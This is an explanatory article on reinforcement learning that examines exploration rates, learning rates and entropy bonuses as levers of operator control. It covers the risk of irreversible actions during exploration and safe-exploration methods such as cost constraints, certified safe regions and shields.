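# Exploration rate and plasticity as means of operator control over learning agents

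## Exploration, learning rates and who sets them

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number (the reward) that scores the result, and changes itself so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. It explores when it tries actions other than the ones it currently rates best, in order to learn from the results. Its plasticity is how readily its behaviour changes in response to new experience. Exploration and plasticity both depend on a few numbers in the training software, which the operator (the person or organisation that runs the agent's training or deployment) can usually read and change. How much power this gives the operator over the agent depends on what each number does and on who or what else can change it.

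### A small agent in a corridor

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, follows an agent along a corridor of three squares with an exit at each end. The agent can move up or down. Leaving by the bottom exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0. One run from a starting square to an exit is an episode. The agent keeps a table that rates each move from each square, with zeros everywhere at the start. Its policy, the rule that turns a situation into an action, is to make the move with the highest rating, apart from an occasional random one. After each move it corrects the table:

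new rating = old rating + learning rate × (reward + 0.9 × best rating on the next square − old rating)

The discount factor of 0.9 makes a reward worth 10% less for each step the agent has to wait for it. Murphy sets the learning rate to 1, so each new estimate replaces the old one. The first episode ends at the bottom exit, and the rating for moving down from the lowest square rises to 1. The rating for the same move from the middle square rises to 0.9 in the second episode, and from the top square to 0.81 in the third, so the whole route is marked out after three episodes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the first episode would have raised the lowest square's rating only to 0.1, and the second would have raised the middle square's only to 0.009.

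In the fifth episode, the agent starts on the top square and explores by moving up, so it leaves by the wrong exit and receives no reward. By then, the value in its table was 0 for that move and 0.81 for the alternative.

Agents with too many situations for a table use a neural network, whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. The update keeps the same shape:

new weights = old weights + learning rate × gradient

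The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises the objective fastest. Policy gradient, one of the standard methods described in *Automated Reinforcement Learning (AutoRL)* (Parker-Holder, Rajan and colleagues, 2022), computes it by multiplying the reward by the change in weights that would make the action just taken more probable.

A high learning rate can nearly stop an agent from exploring, even if nobody changes an exploration setting. Suppose an agent with a single weight chooses between left and right, with even odds when the weight is zero. It goes right once and earns a reward of 1. At a learning rate of 0.1, its chance of going right next time is about 51%. At a learning rate of 10, the chance is above 99%, and the agent will now try left about once in 150 turns.

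### Random choice by epsilon and by temperature

An agent that always took its top-rated action would seldom find out that a rating was wrong. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice. With probability epsilon, the exploration rate, the agent picks at random among all its actions, and otherwise it takes the one it rates best. The random pick can also be the top-rated action, so an agent with two actions and an epsilon of 0.1 takes the lower-rated one 5% of the time.

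Temperature-based choice (also called Boltzmann or softmax choice) gives each action a probability proportional to exp(rating ÷ temperature). Close to zero, the agent almost always takes the top-rated action, and at high temperatures it chooses almost evenly. Murphy compares the two rules for an agent with two actions, A and B:

| Ratings of A and B | Chance of A with epsilon 0.1 | Chance of A with temperature 1 |
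|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 9.00 | 5% | 0% (rounded) |
| 4.00 and 6.00 | 5% | 12% |
| 4.90 and 5.10 | 5% | 45% |
| 5.05 and 4.95 | 95% | 53% |
| 7.00 and 3.00 | 95% | 98% |

Epsilon-greedy choice ignores how bad the alternatives to the top-rated action look. The agent takes an alternative it rates at 1 as often as one it rates at 4.9, and a tiny change that reverses the order of two ratings can move the probability of choosing an action from 5% to 95%. Temperature-based choice rarely takes an action that the agent rates as terrible. This is often safer, but the protection depends on how accurate the ratings are.

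Epsilon fixes the rate of random draws whatever the agent has learned, whereas the effect of a temperature depends on the agent's ratings. The odds depend only on the ratio of ratings to temperature, so if the ratings double during learning, the operator has to double the temperature to keep the odds the same. Epsilon alone doesn't determine how far the agent strays from its usual path, though. Murphy describes a variant in which the agent repeats each randomly chosen action for several steps in a row, so the same epsilon can produce slight jitter around that path or a long excursion away from it.

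Both rules act at the moment of choice. An entropy bonus acts during training, by changing what the agent maximises:

objective = expected reward + coefficient × entropy

Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability over the actions. It is the sum of each action's probability times the logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. For two actions, entropy is 0.69 at even odds, 0.33 at 90 to 10 and 0.06 at 99 to 1. If the entropy bonus has a coefficient of 0.01, a two-action agent can gain at most about 0.007 per step by keeping the odds even, and any reward difference much larger than that will outweigh the bonus. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows more generally that entropy cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of actions, so the best policy with the bonus is still approximately the best without it.

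The entropy bonus and the temperature are closely related. *Count Counts* (2025), a paper on exploration in language models, whose training uses both, shows that the policy with the highest reward plus entropy is a temperature-based one, with the entropy coefficient as the temperature. This policy resembles epsilon-greedy choice only in the unusual case where all the inferior actions are about equally bad. In practice, a new temperature changes the very next action, whereas a new entropy coefficient affects behaviour only through later weight updates, so it has no effect when the learning rate is zero.

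Exploration also affects what the agent learns. On-policy methods learn the value of the behaviour the agent follows, including its random moves, while off-policy methods learn the value of some other behaviour, usually the best one available. Murphy's examples are Sarsa, which is on-policy, and Q-learning, which is off-policy and is the rule the corridor agent used. Suppose a square offers one move worth 1 and another worth −10, and epsilon is 0.1. Sarsa values the square on average at 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−10) = 0.45, while Q-learning values it at 1. The Sarsa agent therefore tends to avoid places where its own random moves do damage. If the operator later lowers epsilon, the Sarsa agent's ratings drift upwards and it may take a different route, while the Q-learning agent's target stays the same.

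Off-policy methods can learn from old logs or from another system's behaviour, but their value estimates can diverge when they combine this data with an approximate value function and updates that build on the agent's own estimates. Murphy reproduces a well-known counterexample with seven states, in which the weights grow without limit even though every reward is zero and a correct set of weights exists.

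### Who holds a setting

A hyperparameter is a setting of the learning algorithm that training itself does not change. Epsilon, the entropy coefficient and the learning rate are hyperparameters by default. A meta-parameter is a setting that a second learning process adjusts. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe this as two nested loops. The inner loop trains the weights under given settings, and the outer loop changes the settings to improve the trained agent's score on some evaluation. In *One Step at a Time* (2021), for instance, the outer loop adjusts the discount and the entropy coefficient by gradient steps while the inner loop updates the weights. The same coefficient can thus be a hyperparameter in one system and a meta-parameter in another, depending on whether a second learning process adjusts it.

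A person, a fixed schedule, an outer loop or the model itself may set the exploration and learning rates. OpenAI's project to train an agent for the video game Dota 2 used the first two. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the team monitored the original run and changed settings when progress levelled off. For a second run, called Rerun, it scheduled the changes in advance, cutting the entropy coefficient from 0.01 to 0.001 on day 33 and the learning rate from 0.00005 to 0.000005 on day 42. The team also planned a further cut in the learning rate but never needed it, because Rerun had already reached the earlier agent's skill. Following such a schedule requires no judgement, but people write it and can depart from it.

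There are good engineering reasons to let an algorithm choose the settings. Parker-Holder and colleagues call tuning by hand tedious, expensive and possibly error-prone. They also say the best values may change a great deal within one run, because the agent generates new training data as its behaviour changes. *A Self-Tuning Actor-Critic Algorithm* (Zahavy, Xu and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses an outer loop to adapt the settings while the agent learns.

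The model itself is the least obvious holder of this control. A recurrent network carries a memory from one step to the next. Parker-Holder and colleagues describe how training such a network across many related tasks can teach it to recognise a new task while acting in it. The agent then adapts through its memory without changing its weights, so a learning rate of zero does not stop it. Murphy notes that this kind of training can also produce actions that serve to gather information, a form of exploration that epsilon does not control.

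### Control and oversight

People who write about supervising AI define "control" and "oversight" differently. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish the two. Control is operational, takes place before or during operation and aims to prevent failures. Oversight is either review after the fact or a matter of policy and governance, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them or creating incentives to avoid them. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, include both functions in oversight, which they define as requiring people to monitor a system and intervene. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) likewise describes an overseer as someone who typically has the authority to influence the system.

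The disagreement is mostly about labels. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, list four things an effective overseer needs: causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. The first two correspond to the distinction between control and oversight. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects, and epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would reduce the risk. For settings, the most useful definition of control is acting on the system, while oversight is knowing when and why to act. Someone who can set epsilon to zero but doesn't know that random actions are breaking equipment has control without oversight. A monitoring team may have the knowledge to see the breakage but be unable to change epsilon. Manheim and Homewood say explicitly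 that oversight meant to prevent harm needs some form of control.

An operator who controls a learning agent through its settings rarely intervenes in any single action. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish a human who acts as a gate, whose contribution the system needs to produce a decision, from one who acts as a switch, who can redirect a process that otherwise runs on its own. Switches include people who step in live, people who review logs and correct future behaviour, and people who set bounds in advance. Baum and Laux illustrate the last group with automatic emergency braking, which happens too fast for anyone to veto, though someone who can adjust its trigger distance still shapes what the car will do. Setting an exploration rate works in much the same way. However, they require that the person be able to inspect the results and revise the choice while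 the system is still in service, so a learning rate that an engineer picked once and nobody can revisit counts as design rather than control.

### Four questions to ask of any setting

These distinctions turn into a short test, which applies to a learning rate as well as to an exploration rate:

1. Can the operator change it while the agent runs?
2. Does behaviour respond by a predictable amount?
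3. Can the agent or another optimiser offset the change?
4. Does a warning arrive in time to use it?

An operator may be unable to change a setting during a run even if the code permits it. Gaube and colleagues include authority, skill, effort and the economic cost of delay among the factors that determine whether an intervention is really available. How quickly the setting takes effect also matters. Changing epsilon or temperature affects the agent's next action, while changing an entropy coefficient affects its behavior only through further training.

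The settings differ most in how predictable their effects are. Halving epsilon halves the rate of random draws, whatever the agent, though the operator can't be sure what those random actions will lead to. The effect of an entropy bonus is less predictable. *StaQ* (2025) reports a failure on MountainCar, a standard test in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The agent began with nearly even odds over its actions, which is nearly maximum entropy, but those odds never produced a reward to learn from, so it stayed where it was. The paper concludes that the bonus is a heuristic for exploration and guarantees nothing. Training is erratic in other ways too. Parker-Holder and colleagues note that even a perfect set-up occasionally fails outright, and that results can vary widely between runs with the same settings.

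Changing a setting gives an operator little control if something else cancels the change, even if it takes effect promptly. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for means of influence that only seem to work, such as a broken stop button. A setting can become one without any visible fault. If an operator lowers an entropy coefficient that an outer loop also adjusts, the outer loop may raise it again at its next step because a higher value improved the score it is maximising. Growing ratings can similarly cancel a change to a temperature. Ordinary optimisation is enough to produce both effects, even if the agent doesn't want to resist.

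The operator can use these controls to prevent harm only if there is time to act first. Manheim and Homewood count it as a basic failure of supervision when harm arrives faster than people can understand and react. Gaube and colleagues make a similar point about the gap between the first sign of trouble and the failure. An agent that acts ten times a second with an epsilon of 0.01 makes a random draw about every ten seconds, so an operator who reads the logs once a week will find some 60,000 random draws that the agent has already carried out. Lowering epsilon at that point reduces the risk only from then on. If one bad draw can do irreversible harm, the operator needs to set the lower value before the agent starts.

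## How much danger a fixed exploration rate removes

How low an exploration rate has to be depends largely on how often the agent will face a dangerous choice. Take a state with five actions. The agent prefers a safe one, three others are harmless, and the fifth is irreversible, such as deleting the only copy of an archive. With epsilon at 0.05, the agent picks at random on 5% of its visits, and a fifth of those picks land on the irreversible action, which makes the chance 0.01 a visit. The chance of never taking it is then:

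survival = (1 − epsilon ÷ 5)^visits

With an epsilon of 0.05, the agent has about a 0.004% chance of surviving 1,000 visits. Lowering epsilon to 0.001 raises that chance to about 82%, but it falls to about 14% over 10,000 visits.

The agent's survival depends on how many random picks it makes, and epsilon only determines how often it makes them. Each pick has an 80% chance of missing the irreversible action, so the agent has about an 11% chance of surviving ten picks. At an epsilon of 0.05, ten picks take about 200 visits, and at 0.001 they take about 10,000. The delay is useful if someone spots the danger or the agent goes out of service first. But for a 99% chance of surviving 10,000 visits, epsilon would have to be about 0.000005, and the agent would then have a 95% chance of never making a random pick in that state. No value of epsilon lets the agent sample each harmless alternative more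 often than the irreversible action.

Lowering epsilon reduces risk far more when harm takes several wrong actions in a row. If it takes three particular random actions in succession, the chance per attempt is one in a million at an epsilon of 0.05 and about eight in a trillion at 0.001, so cutting epsilon fiftyfold makes the sequence 125,000 times rarer. This holds only if the agent draws each random action independently and would not choose any of the three as its preferred action. Repeating each random action for several steps removes much of the protection.

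Periodic resets also limit the damage. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, uses the same kind of product and points out that resetting confines the risk to a finite window. If the operator resets the example after every 50 visits, the agent completes about 61% of runs safely at an epsilon of 0.05, and a failure affects only the rest of that run. Resetting is easy in a simulator, but a deleted archive can't be reset. The paper also concludes that agents without resets inevitably become trapped whenever they can't completely avoid irreversible hazards. That is true for a fixed epsilon but too strong in general, because the probability of survival can stay above zero if the chance of failure per visit shrinks fast enough.

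### Schedules that shrink

Many training runs start with a high epsilon and lower it over time. The table compares two such schedules with the fixed rates. Here, t is the number of times the agent has visited the dangerous state.

| Epsilon | Survival, 1,000 visits | Survival, 10,000 visits | Survival, 1 million visits | Survival, unlimited visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.004% | 0% (rounded) | 0% (rounded) | 0% |
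| 0.001 | 82% | 14% | 0% (rounded) | 0% |
| 1/t | 22% | 14% | 5% | 0% |
| 1/t² | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |

Under the 1/t schedule, the agent eventually takes the irreversible action with probability 1, though it may take a very long time. Halving its chance of survival takes about 32 times as many visits. Under 1/t², almost all of the risk comes in the first few visits, and most of it on the first, when epsilon is 1 and the agent has a 20% chance of choosing the irreversible action.

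The outcomes differ because the epsilons have different sums. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so an agent that stayed intact would make infinitely many random picks. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … is about 1.64, which is the average number of random picks the schedule will ever produce in that state. This gives the agent a 70% chance of survival, but it learns little. Each harmless alternative has at most a 30% chance of ever being picked at random, so if one of them is the best action, the agent will probably never find out. When random picks are uniform, any schedule that guarantees the agent will try the best action also guarantees it will try the irreversible one.

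Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues (2000), in *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, call the usual requirement "greedy in the limit with infinite exploration". The agent must try every action infinitely often in every state it keeps visiting, while its choices approach the top-rated ones. They show that an epsilon of c ÷ (visits to the state) meets this requirement for any c between 0 and 1, and that Sarsa with a table of ratings then converges to the best policy, given suitable learning rates. In the example, with c set to 0.5, survival is about 47% after 1,000 visits and 24% after a million, and it continues to fall toward zero. The proof avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can reach every state from every other, so no action is irreversible.

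Singh and colleagues also write that an agent adapts more and more slowly as its exploration decays. Persistent exploration keeps the agent adaptable, but its actions never settle fully on the best ones. An operator whose agent works in a changing environment may therefore want to raise epsilon again later, after which the risk starts to build again.

### Two routes past the same cliff

So far we have taken the number of visits as given, but a learning agent partly determines how often it goes near danger. Cliff walking, a standard textbook example, illustrates this. The agent crosses a grid from one bottom corner to the other, with a cliff along the bottom edge between them. It loses 1 point for each move and 100 for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. With four possible moves and an epsilon of 0.1, the chance of a random step in any particular direction is 2.5%.

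Q-learning finds the shortest route, which runs along the edge of the cliff. Sarsa, whose ratings allow for the random steps, learns a longer route through the upper part of the grid. In the usual layout, the short route passes ten cliff squares, so a random step sends the agent over the edge on more than a fifth of its attempts, while a single random step from the upper route doesn't reach the cliff. The Q-learning agent therefore scores worse than the Sarsa agent during training, although it has learned the route that would be best without random steps.

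An operator who knows only that epsilon is 0.1 can't tell which of these risks the agent faces. The route can also change with epsilon. In a three-state example from Singh and colleagues, one action is worth 75.8 and another 74.9 if the agent never explores. If it explores half the time, the second action is better, at 58.8 to 58.6. Lowering epsilon for an on-policy agent therefore reduces random steps but may move its route closer to the edge. Raising it again could be worse than never having lowered it, because the agent would take the extra random steps along the edge until its ratings adjusted.

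Sarsa's caution also depends on the agent surviving its falls, because it learns to keep away from the cliff by receiving the 100-point penalty and starting again. At a real cliff, the first fall would end the learning, so this kind of caution suits mistakes that are harmful but repeatable.

### Why an optimal learner must try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that agents that meet a certain standard of eventual success cannot learn everything they need without taking fatal risks. This holds even if they explore by a more intelligent method than random picks.

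The standard is asymptotic optimality, in the two versions that *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) proposed. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is a weighted average of the future rewards expected from the agent's current position. In the strong version, the agent's value must approach the best achievable value with probability 1, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. The weak version requires only that the gap between these two values, averaged over time, shrink to zero.

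This standard is lenient in one way, because it compares the agent with the best anyone could do from the agent's current situation. Once every action is equally bad, any action counts as optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) observes that the standard therefore gives an agent no incentive to avoid traps. It even requires the agent to explore them, in case one contains hidden treasure.

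Cohen and colleagues turn that observation into a theorem with one assumption about the true environment, which they call No Heaven: no sequence of actions leads to near-maximal reward forever. For the strong version, the proof goes roughly like this:

1. Suppose that a recognisable situation keeps recurring, and that the agent tries some course of action there n times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that matches the real one until try number n + 1, after which every reward is maximal. The agent never makes that try, so it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way.
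3. In the second environment, the best achievable value is 1 whenever the agent could make the extra try. By the No Heaven assumption, the agent's own value stays short of 1. The gap never closes, so the agent fails the standard in that environment.
4. An agent that meets the standard everywhere must therefore try every computable course of action infinitely often in every such situation.
5. If one course of action destroys the agent with a probability of at least q each time, the chance of surviving n separate tries is at most (1 − q)^n, which falls to zero.

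The agent can escape destruction only if the opportunities for it stop recurring, a condition Cohen and colleagues call incapacitation. They argue that a person or an autopilot with no way of reaching a destructive outcome has lost a great deal of ordinary ability, though they accept that the word doesn't fit a chess program. The theorem is therefore that the agent ends up destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1. The weak version of the standard gives nearly the same result, but for opportunities that recur with a positive long-run frequency.

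The definition of "incapacitated" requires only that destruction be inaccessible to the agent. A robot arm meets it if an operator fits a mechanical stop so that the arm can't wreck itself, though the arm may be just as useful as before. The result also holds for events other than the agent's own destruction, such as wiping a database or injuring a bystander. Either the event happens or the agent stops having recurring chances to cause it. This gives operators a reason to put such events out of the agent's reach instead of relying on it to explore rarely.

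Epsilon-greedy agents generally don't meet the standard. Cohen and colleagues note that a 1/t schedule may miss features of an environment that appear only once every 2^t steps, and that a slower schedule can miss even rarer ones. The part of the argument that leads to destruction still applies to a fixed epsilon. Whenever a situation recurs, the agent has some small chance of taking any given short sequence of actions, so it eventually takes that sequence. It therefore runs the same long-term risk of destruction as an agent that meets the standard, but with no guarantee of ever behaving optimally.

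### How realistic the assumptions are

The theorem's most demanding condition is that the agent must succeed in every computable environment. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* proves that no computable agent can do this, so the theorem describes idealised learners that nobody can build exactly. It is best read as a warning about what designers should aim for. The theorem also gives no timescale, so an agent that faces a rare danger might survive for longer than people need it.

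An agent can avoid the conclusion by accepting that it may miss something. Cohen and colleagues give the example of an agent that weighs possible environments by their probability. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that the date never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed try at step 100, another try is worth at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It isn't asymptotically optimal, because it might never find the higher reward. Cohen and colleagues consider this behaviour reasonable given the alternative.

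No Heaven is a milder condition that allows maximal rewards infinitely often, provided they don't fill nearly all of the future the agent cares about. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything even when this condition fails.

Most theory of exploration makes the opposite kind of assumption, called ergodicity, that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other and so can recover from any mistake. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012) objects that most physical systems would break before an agent had explored them to any reasonable extent. Ergodicity is a reasonable assumption for a game that restarts, but a poor one for an agent that handles machinery or spends money. Cohen and colleagues add that wrongly assuming ergodicity is unlikely to be a small error. An algorithm designed for one kind of noise often does only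 slightly worse under another, whereas an algorithm designed as if every mistake were recoverable may fail catastrophically.

Outside help can also reduce the danger of exploration. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can learn well despite irreversible actions if it can consult a mentor and transfer knowledge between similar states. Cohen and colleagues' agent, Mentee, also leaves exploration to a mentor. Cohen gives blunter advice in a forum post, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it."

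### What it costs to set epsilon to zero

An agent that never explores can settle permanently on an inferior action. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes the classic case, in which the agent starts with one sample of each action. If the best action returns 0 and another returns 1, the agent never tries the best one again. Suppose the best action returns 1 60% of the time and the only other action does so 50% of the time. The agent then has a 0.4 × 0.5 = 20% chance of getting stuck this way, and if it does, it earns on average a sixth less reward than it could from then on.

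*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) cites earlier proofs that a greedy agent remains substantially likely to fail even if it starts with many samples. In a standard test on 2,000 random problems with ten actions each, greedy agents found the best action in only about a third of them and earned about 1 point per step, when the best possible was about 1.55.

Slivkins and colleagues also work out when greedy choice fails, for problems in which the agent knows what patterns the rewards can follow. The cause is a "decoy", a false account of the rewards that makes an inferior action look best while correctly predicting that action's own payoff. The agent keeps choosing the inferior action and getting the payoff it expected, so it never discovers the error. If a decoy exists and the agent starts with one sample per action, the chance of getting stuck may be very small, but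 it is never zero. Without a decoy, greedy choice succeeds, and so does almost any sensible algorithm.

In some tasks, an agent loses very little by not exploring. A shop that observes each day's demand can calculate afterwards how any other order would have turned out. Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?*, prove that greedy agents learn such tasks efficiently, and in their simulations these agents beat versions that explored deliberately. The proof requires that the agent already know the reward rule and the effects of its own actions, so that only outside events such as demand remain uncertain. If either is unknown, every purely greedy algorithm has some problem on which its losses grow in proportion to time. An operator can therefore set epsilon to zero with little loss of performance when the agent's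 actions are well understood, but in those cases the agent also had the least to learn from exploring.

Setting epsilon to zero doesn't stop a learning agent from trying new actions. In cliff walking, the agent's ratings of its moves usually start at zero and every move has a negative reward, so an untried move always rates higher than a tried one. The cliff begins right next to the starting square. A greedy agent will therefore step off it within its first four choices there, without making any exploratory moves.

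Neural networks add a less obvious source of exploration. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often the top-rated action changes while an agent learns to play Atari games. In a typical run, a single update changed the top-rated action in about 10% of states. When they asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a change that large would take, the median guess was 1,000. Late in training on Pong, when the score had stopped improving, each update still changed about 5% of top-rated actions.

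This churn was often enough to replace random exploration. Agents still learned well in many games with epsilon at zero after the first 2% of training. Schaul and colleagues then also removed most of the churn from the agents' behaviour by having them act on a copy of the network that was updated only every 120,000 frames, and performance collapsed in most of the games. An operator who sets epsilon to zero while the weights are still changing therefore removes only part of the exploration. The churn remains, as does any exploration that the policy has learned. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions that the agent rates nearly as highly as its current top choice. That should help if the agent already gives deadly actions very low ratings, but it gives no protection against a deadly action that the agent mistakenly rates highly.

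## Safe exploration by constraints, overrides and mentors

An exploration rate applies equally to every untried action, so an operator who lowers it to prevent a disaster also gives up harmless experiments. Other methods control which actions the agent tries, but they need some knowledge of the danger beforehand. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) illustrates this with the "Heaven or Hell problem", in which an agent has two actions, one with unlimited reward and one with unlimited loss, and can only guess which is which. The operator has to provide some way to distinguish them, such as a measure of harm, a region known to be safe, a model of the environment or a person to ask. Some of these methods protect people throughout training, others only near the end.

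### Reward within a cost limit

Constrained reinforcement learning measures harm separately from reward. The agent receives a cost at each step, which might be 1 if a robot touches something fragile and 0 otherwise. It maximises its reward while keeping its average cost per episode within a limit that the operator sets.

Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, describe a common way to enforce the limit. The agent trains on a penalised reward, and a second update adjusts the penalty:

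penalised reward = reward − multiplier × cost

new multiplier = old multiplier + step size × (average cost − limit)

The multiplier sets the penalty for harm and never goes below zero. With a limit of 25 and a step size of 0.01, an average cost of 60 raises it by 0.35, and an average cost of 15 lowers it by 0.1. The operator decides how much harm to allow, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that brings the agent down to that amount.

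A designer could instead fix the penalty by hand, but Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out in advance which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing.

Because the multiplier rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit, this method enforces the limit towards the end of training at best. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, tried to enforce it at every update. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that stay close to the current policy and have an estimated cost within the limit. It has to stay close because the estimates come from the current policy's experience and become unreliable further away.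 Achiam and colleagues also prove a bound on how far an update can overshoot:

cost after update ≤ limit + √(2 × δ) × γ × ε ÷ (1 − γ)²

Here, δ is how far the policy may move in one update and γ is the discount factor. The symbol ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any one state, and is unrelated to the exploration rate.

The bound can be very loose. If δ is 0.01, γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1, it allows the cost to exceed the limit by 140. When each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost can't exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues also give a stricter update that would satisfy the limit every time, as long as the first policy does. But its steps would be too small to be practical, so people use an approximation.

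OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) let researchers compare such methods on the same tasks. A simulated robot has to reach goals, press buttons or push a box through a cluttered space whose layout changes every episode. The 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two densities of obstacles. Each step with an unsafe contact adds 1 to the agent's cost, an episode lasts 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25. They compared two standard algorithms that ignore cost, PPO and TRPO, with versions of both that use a multiplier and with constrained policy optimisation. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as multiples of PPO's results. "Excess cost" is how far the agent exceeded the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" covers all of training.

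| Method | Reward | Excess cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The versions with a multiplier came close to meeting the limit but earned only a quarter to a third of PPO's reward. Constrained policy optimisation earned much more but exceeded the limit by more than half as much as PPO did. Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors and note that this result contradicts earlier ones from Achiam and colleagues. Ray's team tuned every method by hand, so the table doesn't show the best each could do.

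An agent that met the limit throughout training could still have done a lot of damage. Two of the three robots trained for 10 million steps, which at 25 unsafe steps per 1,000 allows 250,000 unsafe steps. An agent can also meet an average limit despite one very unsafe episode. If 39 episodes have no unsafe steps and one has 1,000, the average is exactly 25. Kushwaha and colleagues therefore distinguish limits on average cost from limits that must hold at every step. For example, exceeding its maximum torque once may permanently damage a robot arm. Engineers often enforce per-step limits with a mechanism outside the learning algorithm.

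The operator also has to write the cost function, and the agent is free to do any harm that the function leaves out. In one Safety Gym task, a vase stands in the robot's way, but the cost function doesn't penalize hitting it. Ray and colleagues respond to the objection that constraints only move the problem of describing what people want from one function to another. They say that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs too. They also expect a rule against hitting people to remain useful whatever the robot is building, while a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. This is a good argument for keeping the two functions separate, but it doesn't address harms that nobody thought to label as harmful.

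### Ground that the agent can certify as safe

If one violation would end the mission, the agent needs evidence that a place is safe before it goes there. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, gets this evidence from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives an estimate and a margin of error for points nobody has measured. SafeOpt tries only options that are very likely to be safe, given the margin of error. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) explain in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that SafeOpt assumes the agent can jump straight to any option. An agent that has to travel also needs a safe route to the new place and a safe way back, and later methods added both conditions.

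Murali and colleagues' own algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, starts from a few states that the operator knows to be safe. Suppose a rover must keep its safety score above 0. It has measured a score of at least 0.6 where it stands, and the operator has told it that the score changes by at most 0.2 per metre. Everywhere within 3 metres must then be safe. The rover discards any of these places that it can't reach or return from, such as a flat crater floor with walls too steep to climb. It then travels over safe ground to the place on the edge of the safe region where it is least certain of the score, and takes a new measurement there to identify more safe ground. When the remaining uncertainty is small enough, it stops expanding the region and starts looking for reward inside it.

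The guarantee holds both during and after learning. With a probability the operator chooses, such as 95%, the agent never enters an unsafe state. This probability covers the entire run, so the risk doesn't build up with every visit as it does with a fixed epsilon.

In tests on artificial grids and real Martian terrain data, CoLSafe-MDP found nearly three times as many safe states as a method based on Gaussian processes, and it never violated the safety limit. It was also much faster because it uses a weighted average of nearby measurements, which takes the same time to update regardless of the total number of measurements. The work of updating a Gaussian process grows with the cube of that number.

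However, the operator must tell the agent in advance where every move leads, so that it has only the safety scores and rewards to discover. The operator must also supply a figure for how quickly safety can change. If the true figure in the example were 0.4 per metre, the rover could be sure of only the 1.5 metres around it, but it would treat ground up to 3 metres away as safe. The figure therefore matters as much to safety as epsilon does in a simpler agent, and the rover can't test it without taking the risk it is meant to prevent.

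### Shields that remove actions

A shield is a program between the agent and its environment that stops unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two versions. The first gives the agent a list of safe actions at every step. The second lets the agent choose freely and replaces only unsafe choices.

A shield would remove deletion from the actions available to the agent that might delete the only copy of an archive. The agent could then set epsilon to 1 and try the harmless alternatives any number of times.

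A shield also has to block actions that make a later failure unavoidable. A car five metres from a wall at motorway speed hasn't hit anything yet, but no action can prevent the crash. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (2022) therefore counts a state as safe only if the agent has some strategy that keeps it safe forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits only actions that keep the agent in such states.

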